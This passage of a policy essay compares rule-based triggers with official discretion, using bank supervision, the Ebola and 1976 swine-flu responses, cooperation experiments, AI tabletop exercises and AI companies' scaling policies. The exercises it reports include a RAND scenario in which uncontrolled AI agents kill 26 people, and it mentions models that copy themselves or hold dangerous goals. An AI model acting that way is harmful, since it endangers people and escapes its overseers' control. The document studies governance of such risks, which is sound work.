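The FDIC had better results with the mutual savings banks it was responsible for, which were similar to the thrifts and had also lost money when interest rates rose. It gave some of them extra time too, but it restricted their growth and had the money to close the worst. Some failed later, but their failures cost far less than those of the thrifts. This is the FDIC's own account, though a national commission gave similar reasons for the agency's success.

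Supervisors with discretion were too slow to close failing thrifts, but this was not inevitable. A rule requiring prompt closure would probably have worked better than discretion if Congress had also funded the closures. Without the money, supervisors could not have obeyed the rule. A law requiring an agency to halt AI research at a company would have a similar weakness if the agency had no staff who could tell whether the research had stopped.

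### Prompt corrective action

Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to take stronger steps as a bank's capital falls. These were the main thresholds when the financial crisis began:

| Category | Capital threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% of risk-weighted assets, or below 4% of total assets | The bank submits a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and may not grow until the supervisor accepts it |
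| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% of risk-weighted assets, or below 3% of total assets | The supervisor takes at least one action from a list |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% of total assets or less, by a stricter measure of capital | The supervisor generally closes the bank within 90 days |

(Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily.)

The list of remedies in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* includes making the bank sell shares, limiting the interest it pays on deposits and dismissing its managers. The last item is any other action that the supervisor thinks would work better. Supervisors must act but may choose the remedy, so the law is a partial commitment, close to the required minimum response in the economic theory of delegation. The law comes close to fixing a single remedy only at the lowest level of capital.

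The system had an easy start, as the economy grew for most of the next 15 years and no bank failed from June 2004 to January 2007. Then the financial crisis hit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 569 banks that fell below a threshold between 2006 and September 2010 in its review *Bank Regulation* (2011). Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without falling below a threshold.

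The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets at the 270 banks that met a trigger before failing and 29.1% at the 25 that didn't. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at the banks that had met a trigger, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result is only weak evidence against automatic triggers. The 25 banks are a poor comparison group, since they tended to be larger and may have relied more on depositors who could leave quickly. The figures also cover only banks that failed. Supervisors told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that survived for this reason would not appear in the figures. This is the reverse of Bartholomew's bias, because the missing banks are the ones that a rule may have saved.

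The rule may also have sped up closures. Thrifts closed between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average. The 1991 law generally requires closure within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, a point it should reach while it still has some capital. Supervisors told GAO that the deadline helped state officials resist pressure to delay closures, and that the advance notice led buyers to offer more for failed banks.

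A bank that closes with capital of nearly 2% of its assets should cost the insurer very little if its accounts are right. Median losses were more than a quarter of assets, so the accounts were probably badly out of date, though some of the loss must have come from selling assets in a slump. A bank's reported capital falls only after it recognises its losses, which can be long after its borrowers stop paying.

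Other measures gave earlier warning. In the third quarter of 2007, bad loans were 2.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 0.8% at healthy ones. Two quarters later the figures were 4.5% and 1.3%. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

Many banks also deteriorated too quickly for supervisors to apply graduated steps in order. Of the 270 that met a trigger and failed, 108 had already passed the first threshold when supervisors identified them. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A law that prescribed mild steps at one level of AI research automation and severe ones at the next could have the same problem if a company passed both levels between reports.

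Supervisors were free to act before the triggers and had the information to do so. More than four-fifths of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days, and 28% had received none until the last 90. These figures exclude actions that the capital triggers required. Supervisors improved, and among banks that failed later, the shares fell to about 22% and 8%.

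Hindsight makes this look worse than it was, because many banks on such lists recover, and treating them all harshly would have hurt sound banks too. But the pattern was old. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), published shortly before Congress passed the law, found that supervisors preferred to work informally with troubled banks, and that in about half of 72 sampled cases the bank's capital or underlying problems did not improve.

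In 2011 the auditors recommended that supervisors consider triggers based on something other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. The supervisors considered such triggers but did not add any.

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Depositors withdrew their money so fast that both banks failed before their reported capital fell below any threshold that would have triggered action. The banks' rapid growth had been an earlier sign of trouble. Between 2019 and 2021 Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, against a median of 33% at similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

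Discretion failed as well. Supervisors had identified problems at the banks as early as 2018. They began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation*, an early review of the two cases, they did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed. The remedies were ordinary ones, such as holding more cash and protecting the bank against rising interest rates.

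GAO reports that Congress had still not added other triggers by February 2026, and that in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns. The capital triggers have thus stayed in place through more than thirty years of warnings that they come too late. This record is a reason to doubt the claim, often made by people who propose a trigger for AI, that a legislature could correct it later.

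### A buffer that officials were slow to raise

Prompt corrective action deals with banks one at a time. After the financial crisis, regulators also wanted a way to prepare the whole banking system for a slump. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement that authorities raise in good times and remove in bad ones. According to the ESRB (2014), the European Union's board for risks to the whole financial system, the buffer is meant to help banks absorb unexpected losses while continuing to lend.

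A formula guides the size of the buffer. It uses the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far total lending, as a percentage of national income, stands above its long-term trend. If the gap is G percentage points, then:

buffer = 0.3125 × G − 0.625

The result is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. The formula applies to gaps between 2 and 10 points. The buffer is zero below that range and 2.5% above it, though the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* notes that authorities can set a higher rate when the gap exceeds 10 points.

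Unlike the thresholds in prompt corrective action, the formula is only advisory. The Financial Stability Board (2010) says it "will feed into" national decisions, and each country's authority chooses the rate. EU law requires national authorities to calculate the rate the formula gives, but they can set a different one if they explain why.

By the end of 2019, after a decade of recovery, only about a dozen countries and territories, most of them in Europe, had a buffer above zero. The United States had never raised its buffer. European officials often blame an "inaction bias", their name for inaction drift.

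But a buffer of zero doesn't prove drift. Lending had fallen below its trend in many countries after 2008, so the formula itself often gave zero. It gave zero for Britain, but because it wasn't binding, the Bank of England was able to raise the buffer to 1% in response to risks that the formula missed.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator of financial vulnerability across many countries and past crises. It also accepts that many criticisms have merit, including those about practical measurement problems. One such problem is that a long boom pulls up the long-term trend, so when lending collapses, the gap can stay negative for years even if risks are building again.

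There is some better evidence of drift in how countries organised the decision. In 2020 Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if they had a financial stability committee with strong powers and few member agencies. If every authority simply set the rate that the risks called for, the make-up of a committee should matter much less. (Countries that worry more about financial crises may also create stronger committees, so this isn't conclusive.)

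Even authorities that did act could act too late, because banks usually get a year to build up the capital. In 2019 Germany announced a buffer of 0.25%, to take effect in July 2020, but the authorities cancelled the buffer when the pandemic arrived, before any bank had to hold it. Authorities elsewhere that had raised the buffer earlier could release it in March 2020, which gave their banks more room to absorb losses.

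Since then many authorities have adopted a "positive neutral" rate, which keeps the buffer above zero even when risks look normal. The Bank of England had described such a policy in 2016, with a rate of about 1%, which it later raised to 2%. Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, among others, adopted similar policies. In October 2022 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, said it saw benefits in letting authorities set a positive neutral rate. The main reason for the policy is that authorities can't reliably identify risks in time. The pandemic also showed that a shock can come from outside the financial system, with no lending boom beforehand.

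The remedy in banking is fairly well known. Nobody doubts that extra capital absorbs losses, but experts disagree about how much is worth having. Authorities chose to rely less on a trigger rather than look for a better one. With a positive neutral rate, the protection stays in place unless officials decide to remove it. Amodei's proposed wait between models has the same advantage, since it would apply without anyone first having to show that acceleration had begun.

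Whether the new default works better is still uncertain. It has been in use for only a few years, the buffers are small, and an authority that can adopt a neutral rate can also abandon it when banks complain. The default also has a cost every year, even when nothing goes wrong. That cost may be acceptable for a permanent buffer of 1% or 2%, but a permanent limit on AI research could cost much more.

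### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa probably began in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea's government reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in March 2014, and by June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling it out of control. The WHO declared an international emergency on August 8. By then nearly 1,000 people had died, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

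The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

Health workers knew how to stop Ebola, even though no vaccine or drug had been approved. They had ended earlier outbreaks by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. When an infected traveller brought the disease to Lagos in July 2014, Nigeria used these methods and held the outbreak to 20 cases. But nobody knew how large an effort West Africa would need, because Ebola had never spread so widely through crowded cities.

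Discretion therefore erred towards inaction. A rule might have brought the declaration forward by about two months. If the WHO had been required to declare an emergency once Ebola reached three countries, for example, it would have done so around the end of May, when Sierra Leone confirmed its first cases. But this threshold is easy to choose with hindsight, and a declaration does not itself provide treatment. Foreign governments sent most of their help in September and later, and might have been slow after an earlier declaration too.

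### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The strain resembled the virus that experts then blamed for the pandemic of 1918. Within weeks the director of the Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating the whole country, and in March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would do it.

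The virus never spread beyond the base, but vaccination began in October. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. The government suspended the programme. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case in 100,000 vaccinations.

Officials understood the remedy fairly well in this case. Influenza vaccines worked, and manufacturers could make one for the new strain. The main surprise was the rare side effect, though trials also showed that a single dose didn't protect children well. Officials were wrong about the danger, and they used their discretion to do too much.

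Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg examined the episode in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote for the government. Among other things, they criticised officials for deciding more than they had to. Only making the vaccine was urgent, because it took months, so the government could have ordered it in March, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread before vaccinating anyone. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, had asked what evidence should decide between storing the vaccine and using it, but the others did not pursue the question.

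Whether a rule would have prevented the mistake depends on what it required. A rule requiring mass vaccination whenever a new influenza strain passed between people would have produced the same mistake. If the government had committed to making the vaccine at once but using it only if the virus appeared outside Fort Dix, the vaccine would have stayed in storage. This second plan is a partial commitment, in which the government automatically takes a first step that is easy to reverse and takes the step that is hard to reverse only if a trigger is met.

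### Why officials erred in opposite directions

In 1976 officials expected much more blame for failing to prevent a pandemic than for giving an unnecessary vaccine, which seemed likely to do little harm beyond wasted money and sore arms. Thrift supervisors in the 1980s had nearly the opposite incentives. Closing a thrift meant an immediate loss and an angry owner, while the losses from waiting were hidden in the accounts and might fall to a successor.

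Officials with discretion seem to avoid whichever mistake they expect more blame for, and that doesn't always lead to inaction. The downsides of slowing AI research would be more visible than the benefits, so the thrifts and the capital buffers are probably the closer comparisons. That could change after a serious AI accident. Frightened officials with full discretion might then choose something drastic, and a rule written in calmer times could restrain them.

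One error can also affect the next decision. In 2009 the WHO declared an emergency over a new influenza virus within days of learning of its spread. The pandemic was milder than many had feared, and critics accused the organisation of exaggerating. Some observers think this experience made the WHO more hesitant about Ebola five years later, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the political worries in the WHO's own documents.

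### The current health rules

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, combine a rule with discretion. Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing certain events. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, a single case is enough. For anything else, officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must report the event if they answer yes to at least two.

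The WHO's director-general then uses judgement to decide whether to declare an emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. The regulations set out criteria but no numerical threshold. The accompanying recommendations to governments aren't binding, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. This expiry is similar to the lapse date in a holding action.

These regulations already applied in 2014. Guinea took about three months to identify Ebola, and no reporting rule could have helped before then. The report then went to the WHO within days, but the emergency declaration took more than four months. This difference is only weak evidence for rules, since sending a report is far easier than declaring an emergency.

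Covid-19 exposed a different weakness, which was that declaring an emergency did not require governments to act and left them full discretion over the response. The committee was divided on January 23, 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later. That was fairly quick, but many governments did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the events, called February a lost month.

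After much criticism of two earlier delays, governments agreed to add a higher, clearer level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", through amendments that took effect in September 2025. The director-general still decides when to declare it, and the declaration doesn't oblige governments to adopt any particular remedy.

### Limits of the record

These cases are few, and people remember them because something went wrong. When a supervisor persuades a bank to raise capital in time, few people hear about it, and Nigeria's Ebola outbreak, which ended at 20 cases, is much less famous than the epidemic elsewhere in West Africa. Since most unnoticed successes would come from discretion, the famous cases probably make officials with discretion look worse than they are. Rules also have unnoticed successes, as when banks hold extra capital to stay away from a threshold.

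None of these cases is a controlled comparison of triggers and discretion. Congress applied prompt corrective action to every insured bank at once, so nobody can observe the same crisis without it. The countries that raised their capital buffers differed in many ways from those that didn't. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the comparison between thrifts and mutual savings banks in the 1980s, but the agencies responsible for them both had discretion and differed mainly in money, staff and closeness to the industry.

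In every case, officials also knew what kind of remedy to use. They could close the bank, raise its capital, isolate the patient or make a vaccine, but they were unsure about timing, strength or whether the danger was real. Uncertainty about the remedy therefore can't be the main cause of the delays, which supports the claim that officials often wait even when they know what to do. But these cases offer little evidence about a rule that prescribes the wrong kind of remedy, which is what opponents of automatic AI triggers fear most.

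## Experiments, simulation exercises and surveys

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and see what difference it makes, which is useful because nobody can rerun a banking crisis or an epidemic under a different rule. However, the participants are usually students playing for small sums.

### A game with a shared disaster

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. The chips stood for efforts to prevent a disaster. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges weren't binding.

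If everyone buys 15 chips, the group just reaches 150 and each player spends €6. A player who buys none while the others buy 15 each saves €6, but the group falls short and that player loses more than €15. So nobody gains by buying fewer than 15, provided the others can be trusted to buy theirs.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the group is certain to be safe only if everyone buys all 20. Each player would then end up with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But within that range, one more chip lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it, so each player does better by not buying the expensive chips.

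The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts:

| Threshold | Loss in a disaster | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference. Both times a group failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players bought fewer than they had pledged.

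Many of these players said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute, so the gap may not be inaction drift, even though it looks like it.

A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), kept the average threshold at 150 but sometimes narrowed the range. If the range is R chips wide, an expensive chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by 15/R euros, at a net cost of €0.95. The two are equal when R is about 15.8, so groups should cooperate when the range is 10 but not when it is 20. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group suffered the disaster.

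### What the game implies for a trigger

The threshold in this game is the amount of effort that is enough, so uncertainty about it most closely corresponds to doubt about how strong an AI remedy must be, which is part of remedy uncertainty. The uncertain loss corresponds to doubt about how dangerous AI self-acceleration is. If governments behaved like these students, they could disagree about the danger and still cooperate, but they would do too little if they didn't know how much slowing was enough. That supports the reply to the argument for discretion, because the ignorance that is supposed to justify leaving the choice open would itself contribute to inaction. The range of views on how much slowing is enough is also very wide, as the gap between Amodei's proposal and Lifland's shows.

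A publicly agreed trigger, such as AI's share of a company's research passing 50%, would give everyone a known line, but crossing it wouldn't itself cause a loss, as falling short of the known threshold of 150 chips did in the game. Rivals would therefore have no more reason to stop at 50% than at 45% or 60%. Similarly, climate negotiators agreed in 2009 on a limit of 2°C of warming, but, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, countries then pledged cuts that were almost certain to miss it.

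A trigger could deter companies and countries if they expected to lose something by crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. An automatic response to AI self-acceleration could also act as a deterrent if it applied to rivals too.

Every chip in the game helps, so players can't choose a remedy that makes the disaster more likely, which is the possibility that worries opponents of rules most. Players also can't wait and learn more before they decide.

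In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of learning more about a threshold partway through a game. Groups of six people had ten rounds in which to pay into a common fund, and lost 90% of their remaining money if the fund ended below the threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 paid in $119 on average, and groups told only that it was between $0 and $240 paid in $101. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, which made no significant difference. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132. They raised their payments at once and finished with $124 on average.

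Groups that got the precise warning still had only a 61% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that got no warning. With ten groups in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. Officials who keep their discretion and hope to cooperate once the evidence improves would apparently need very good evidence, and nobody can yet estimate to within 30%, let alone 10%, how much slowing would make AI self-acceleration safe.

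### Harm through action and harm through inaction

Students in these games had a financial reason to hold back. People may also be reluctant to act when they have nothing to gain by waiting. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that kills some children and a vaccine that prevents it but occasionally kills a child. Many refused the vaccine even when it was much less likely to kill than the disease. They became more reluctant when told that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine and that no test was available to identify those children, although the overall risk was the same. Ritov and Baron attributed this to people noticing that they lacked a relevant fact. An official choosing between remedies for AI self-acceleration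 would notice many missing facts, and might be reluctant to act for the same reason.

Later results were mixed. Connolly and Reb (2003) found no general bias against vaccination and attributed the earlier findings to how the questions were worded. Baron and Ritov (2004) found the bias again with different methods, but also found people with the opposite bias. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples and estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

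So the bias is probably real, though moderate and far from universal, and it can reverse. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) asked people about football coaches whose teams had just lost. When the team had also lost its previous match, people expected a coach who had kept the same line-up to feel more regret than one who had changed it. Without an earlier defeat, they expected the coach who had made changes to feel more regret. A government that has not yet seen an AI disaster is in the position of the coach without an earlier defeat, and one serious accident could put it in the position of the coach who had already lost.

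These experiments ask individuals hypothetical questions, while governments decide through committees, lawyers and ministers, including people whose job is to consider the risks of inaction.

### Officials and experts in simulated crises

Simulation exercises come closer to the real setting, and some involve people closer to the real decision-makers. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks. The criminals behind the attacks were using an AI model from a developer the government had funded. With no clear trigger for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Acting against the developer also meant admitting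 that the government had failed. In Boot and Thakor's model, bank regulators delay to avoid such an admission.

Shamir and colleagues count pre-agreed thresholds among the priorities that emerged from the discussions. This is good evidence that officials felt the lack of a trigger. But all three groups played without one, so the exercise can't show that a trigger would have helped them act faster or choose better.

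RAND, the American research organisation that took part in those sessions, also runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

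At first the participants didn't know who or what had launched the attack, and the possible remedies conflicted. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI system was. Because these remedies differ in kind and choosing the wrong one could do great harm, a law that prescribed either would have been dangerous.

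The players still looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These steps resemble a holding action. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, which is the opposite of inaction drift. But people had already died in this scenario, whereas AI self-acceleration might cause no visible harm until it was far advanced.

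Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials; the rest were analysts, 15 of them junior. RAND staff drew the findings from notes of the discussions and did not count how many players favoured each option.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario in the series, one closer to an AI race. China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year, and an American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help AI companies. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

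Race pressure therefore led some players to respond to the warning by trying to go faster, which goes further than delaying a slowdown. A required minimum response would be especially hard to uphold in that situation, because officials would want to do the opposite. But the players also differed in how they saw the danger, and some may have sincerely judged that speeding up was right. The report doesn't give the players' judgements from before the crisis, so readers can't tell whether those judgements drifted during it or the players had disagreed all along.

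*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about viruses designed with AI. In these exercises, too, recommendations depended on unresolved questions about remedies, such as whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. These three reports cover 20 runs, but RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations, so the published findings may not be typical.

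In the game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies over several years of AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games. It describes races as destabilising and reports that international agreements often emerged but were not always robust. These are the facilitators' impressions, and the game's designers decided how dangerous racing would be when they wrote the rules.

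The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Players acted as governments, companies and AI systems. In one of the scenario's two endings the leading company slows down, and in the other it keeps racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both, so the endings don't show how often players chose to slow down.

Few exercises include the people who would make the decisions. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one that did, in July 2026, when members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. Both Republicans and Democrats took part (Defense One, 2026). But the scenario was a crisis over Taiwan with AI-backed cyberattacks, so it offers little evidence about how legislators would respond to a warning that AI research was speeding up.

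These exercises probably miss some of the inaction that would occur in a real crisis. RAND's facilitators present a crisis and ask for a recommendation within two hours, whereas a real government can avoid a decision by never holding the meeting or by asking for another study. Role-players also face no lobbyists or elections, and those who recommend shutting down an industry don't have to explain the decision to its workers.

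### Public opinion

The reply to the argument for discretion assumes that politics pushes officials towards doing nothing, but public opinion in the United States now seems to push them towards acting. In October, AP-NORC reported that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

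People who answer "too fast" could be thinking of jobs, schools or chatbots as easily as AI self-acceleration, and they don't have to weigh any trade-off. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked about one in 2025 and found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible. Data security is popular in its own right, so the question may exaggerate support for slowing AI down.

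Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies have been running war games that appear to prepare for a possible backlash.

Officials may still put off acting despite opinions like these. A majority that mildly prefers slower progress can have less influence than a few companies with billions of dollars at stake, and polls rarely measure whether people would change their vote over the issue. Voters who want AI to slow down also haven't chosen between a 60-day wait and a cap on computing power, so an official could satisfy many of them with a visible measure that did very little.

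## Case reports: AI companies' own triggers under competition

AI companies have been writing policies that set triggers for themselves since 2023. They can change these policies at any time, but the policies are still the closest thing to a trial of AI triggers set in advance, because the companies have had to decide whether to keep them while competing with one another.

### If-then commitments

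Holden Karnofsky set out the if-then commitments behind these policies in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, the company delays a model if it reaches a stated capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, before the protections are ready. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge.

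The company would then have to make sure that determined users couldn't get such advice from the model, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

This "then" part specifies the result but not the method. Karnofsky suggested some methods, such as having a team try to extract dangerous advice, but thought the practice was still immature. A company could therefore sign the commitment without knowing the remedy, as long as it accepted that the model would stay off if it never found one.

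Karnofsky also addressed the worry that such commitments come too early. He acknowledged that early versions were prototypes that might look foolish within a year or two, and that governments probably shouldn't prescribe specific ones yet. But he argued that companies didn't need perfect foresight, because some protections, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones. Once companies had learned which commitments were practical, perhaps in about two years, regulators could turn them into law.

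Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The primer suggests an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for AI that does AI research. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the terms of the two older ones may have changed.

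| Company | Threshold | Promised response | What happens if rivals do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
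| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | "High": stronger security. "Critical": a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
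| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before large-scale internal use | It said in February 2025 that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether others adopted them |

Anthropic defines the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and further acceleration must seem likely.

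All three companies make some allowance for rivals, but they differ in what they do by default when they lack evidence about those rivals. OpenAI promised to halt at its highest threshold unless it could rigorously confirm that a rival had changed the situation, and it would have to announce any relaxation publicly. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so the default will often apply, and Anthropic's default is to continue.

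Anthropic's policy also recommends measures for the whole industry that are much stricter than its own plans. Under these recommendations, a developer at the threshold for automated research should be able to argue strongly that even state-backed attackers couldn't steal its models, that its own chief executive couldn't misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It has therefore published both the measures it thinks would keep the risk low and the weaker ones it is willing to promise while others compete with it. The difference between them is a rare written record of race pressure, although it is the company's own account.

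### How Anthropic's policy changed

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to pause development and deployment when it couldn't meet the level that a model required. It has revised the policy eight times since. These changes matter most here:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only further tests | At the level first chosen, this ability doesn't call for them |
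| October 2024 | Safeguards must achieve stated outcomes instead of following detailed methods | Understanding of risks and safeguards is still changing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level before it reaches the current one | The promise adds needless complexity |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing models | The dangers at that level don't call for it |
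| February 2026 | Company plans and industry recommendations replace the promise to stop without adequate safeguards | If one company stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the research threshold, even if AI has made it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

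Uncertainty about the remedy was the stated reason for only some of these changes, such as Anthropic's decision to stop prescribing safeguards in detail. The changes to the self-copying and research thresholds addressed the separate problem of where to put a trigger.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave both competition and remedy uncertainty as reasons for changing its commitments. It said it couldn't specify in advance which protections future models would need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. That is a good reason to replace a list with a general requirement to show that the risk is contained, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped promising to halt if it couldn't show this. Only competition explains that, and Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem".

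Anthropic added that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before the promise had required it to pause. An exception for that situation might have been enough, since a footnote in the 2024 policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

The May 2025 change looks more like a trigger redefined at the last moment. Eight days after narrowing the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic applied it for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The stated reason may still be correct, because a bioweapons threat from many ordinary users doesn't depend much on a few employees stealing a model. But a company that couldn't meet the original standard in time would also have had an incentive to reach the same conclusion.

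Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the February rewrite and defended it in the post *responsible scaling policy v3*. He wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

In comments on the same post, one critic recalled Anthropic employees explicitly describing the policy as a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If employees believed this, the promise probably did some good while it lasted, such as by helping to recruit people who cared about it. Removing it then makes the company's next promise less believable.

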